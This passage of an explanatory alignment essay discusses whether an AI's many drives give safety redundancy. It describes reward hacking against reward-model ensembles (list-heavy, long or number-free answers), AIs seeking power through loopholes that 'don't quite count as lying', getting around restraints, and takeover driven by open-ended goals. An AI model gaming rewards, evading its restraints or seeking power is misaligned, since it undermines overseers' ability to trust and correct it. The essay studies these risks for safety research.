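Turner's second reply therefore applies to mistakes that the agent would regret, but not to differences that it would endorse. Shah's example of an AI that covers the universe in clear quartz is a difference that the AI would endorse. If it values pretty, transparent rocks, more reflection won't make it regret the quartz.

The first reply is stronger here. Turner's two pupils can both do well at school because they consider ordinary plans, where their slightly different values mostly lead to the same choices. An AI's version of honesty might also be close enough to ours for ordinary plans. But people want capable planners partly to find plans nobody else would think of, and two versions of a value are most likely to lead to different choices about those plans.

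### Many judges with the same blind spots

Developers have run into a related problem when training language models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. A language model trained to get high scores may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. An obvious remedy is to use several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, so that an error in one model isn't enough to give a bad answer a high score.

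Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this remedy in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained a network five times from different random starting points and fine-tuned each result five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful replies.

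In one test, combining reward models improved the choice of summaries, and it helped more when the models had different pretraining. Either one reward model or a group of five picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with the language model's ordinary output. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining.

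The ensemble didn't end reward hacking, however. About 8% of the answers people preferred were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries became twice as long in one task, but in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. These changes earned high rewards because all the reward models scored them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from the reward models' training data that those models all made the same error.

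Those reward models had at most 3 billion weights, but newer work has found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on math problems using scores from several evaluator models. The scores were smoother than with one evaluator, but the model's real accuracy still collapsed late in training while the combined score kept rising. The model had apparently found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

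Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. Let each of *J* judges make errors with variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of their average error is

*σ*² × [1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*]

As judges are added, the first term approaches zero, but the second approaches *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5, an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only two independent ones. In a test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. A shared cause limits backup drives in the same way.

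Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of unbiased judges rating a better answer. The same would apply to drives, so if all of an agent's drives favor a plan, they may agree only because they share an error.

The results about search are more encouraging. When the judges pick the best of *K* answers, their errors inflate its score by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, leaving aside any fixed bias on that question. Here *v* measures how widely the average error can vary. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of only 1.7, whereas the same increase took the undamaged agent's risk from 1% to 63% in the example with three drives. The results differ because the example treats each plan as either harmless or harmful, while the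 formula measures how wrong a score is and assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Searching more should make an agent's choices only slightly worse if its drives are usually a little wrong and almost never completely wrong. But if they are completely wrong about a few terrible plans, more searching makes the agent more likely to find one.

Reward models are an imperfect comparison for drives. They sit outside the language model, and training pushes the model to get high scores from them, whereas Turner says an agent doesn't try to get high scores from its own values. He could accept all these results as a reason not to build an agent that tries to satisfy a panel of judges. But the results do count against the idea that having many drives would be enough to make such an agent safe.

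### Which drives survive reflection?

An agent that examines its own values may find conflicts that it has to resolve. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the result depends very sensitively on how the agent resolves them.

He points out that people who could never bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or decide that their concern for people nearby was excessive. Reflection on the same drives could therefore either extend the concern or weaken it.

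The stronger drive doesn't necessarily win either. Soares describes someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it, and who might give up the mockery on reflection. This is a problem for any forecast based on the number or strength of an AI's good drives, including the votes between honest and dishonest drives considered earlier. But it can also help people, because a weak drive to protect them might prevail.

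Soares also expects an AI to have many drives besides the good ones. He says that training an AI to think well would reward it for things like understanding the world and using its memory efficiently, and so give it drives toward those too. Even if it also had a drive toward diamonds, he sees no reason to expect reflection to favor that drive. In his view, Turner explains how an agent could learn about its drives but says almost nothing about how it would resolve conflicts between them.

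Pope's partial answer is that the old drives constrain what reflection can do. In his example, a person adopts utilitarianism to choose a charity. He expects the person to look for cases where the principle strongly conflicts with the old drives. Each time they find one, they can change the principle, limit where it applies, or reject it, so the principle survives only if it mostly fits the values they already had.

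If an AI tests new principles against its surviving drives, each drive can expose a bad principle. But if its drive to protect privacy is inactive during a test, the AI may find no conflict over privacy and adopt a principle that ignores it. A temporary failure could then permanently change the AI's values. The old drives also provide no test cases in new domains where they don't apply.

### Would reflection use up the redundancy?

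Settling conflicts might also leave an agent with fewer drives. *Value systematization*, an essay on how AI values might become more coherent, describes an agent that learns to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, separate drives against forging signatures, misquoting people and hiding mistakes might become applications of one principle of honesty. The essay presents this process as the most plausible way for very capable AIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give them a reason to take over.

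Merging drives would remove the agent's backups. In the earlier example with a shared cause, ten drives toward the same thing failed together about 1% of the time. If they merged into one principle that was no more reliable than any one of them, the risk of failure would be 10%. But the principle could also apply to a kind of dishonesty that none of the narrow drives covered. That would make the agent safer in unfamiliar situations if the principle was right, but if it was slightly wrong, every judgment about honesty would contain the same error.

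Pope's account implies less merging, because the old drives remain in place and the new principle has to fit with them. One reader of the essay on systematization asked why an agent would systematize its values at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Another replied that the process need not be deliberate, because a mind might resolve a conflict by gut feeling and gradually build that choice into its understanding of both values.

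There is little direct evidence about this in current models. GPT-5.4 often chose incoherently in Ajayi and colleagues' test, which suggests that its values haven't merged into a single ranking. Its choices were more coherent when it reasoned step by step. This is weak evidence that reasoning moves a model toward such a ranking, since the reasoning may only have helped it read the options more carefully.

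### Tasks for an AI with strange drives

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith asks how safe an AI could be if its good behavior came from a tangle of strange drives. He grants that people shouldn't let such an AI run the world without correction. But for most of the work people want from AI, it only has to follow instructions and reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets, which is easier to achieve.

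Carlsmith compares labeling pictures of cats with producing the most catlike picture possible. An image classifier can label new photographs reliably even if its concept of a cat is somewhat strange, but small flaws in the concept would matter much more in the second task. He thinks a drive against dishonesty can work like the classifier. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

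The drive may not need to match the human concept exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. That difference is a reason for uncertainty, but it leads to disaster only if the AI actually faces a situation where the two differ in a way that permits something terrible. He notes that people's own ideas of honesty differ in odd hypothetical cases, and we still trust many of those people in unusual situations.

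This supports the argument for soft failure, because a surviving drive could be imperfect and still rule out the worst plans. But Carlsmith recognises that search threatens this protection. An AI that pursues a long-term goal but won't lie may look for a way to gain power that doesn't quite count as lying, a problem he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The drive must also be strong enough to stop the AI from lying when the stakes are high, but not so strong that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful.

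Having many drives may add to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mix of preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI would always benefit from more resources. If each of 100 drives had an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be about 63%. Carlsmith replies that an AI with such a drive might still not try to take over, because its other drives could outweigh it. He also doubts that an AI with strange motivations must have many of them, since it might care only about some strange version of reward.

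Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit an AI's opportunities as well as shape its drives. In the example with two working drives, cutting the number of workable harmful plans from 1,000 to 10 lowers the risk from near certainty to about 10%. Limiting opportunities should be easier with moderately capable AIs than with a superintelligence, which might have so many ways to gain power that blocking some would make little difference.

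How well the surviving drives protect also depends on the AI's task. An AI that watches other systems for suspicious behavior can do useful work with only short-term aims, so it has little reason to seek power that would take years to become useful. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years has a constant reason to get around its restraints, so its drives have to withstand a much longer search for ways around them. Carlsmith thinks that if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, people could safely get a great deal of help from them, including with alignment research. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep AIs smarter than people from seeking power, and he wants some of that research to go toward finding an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.
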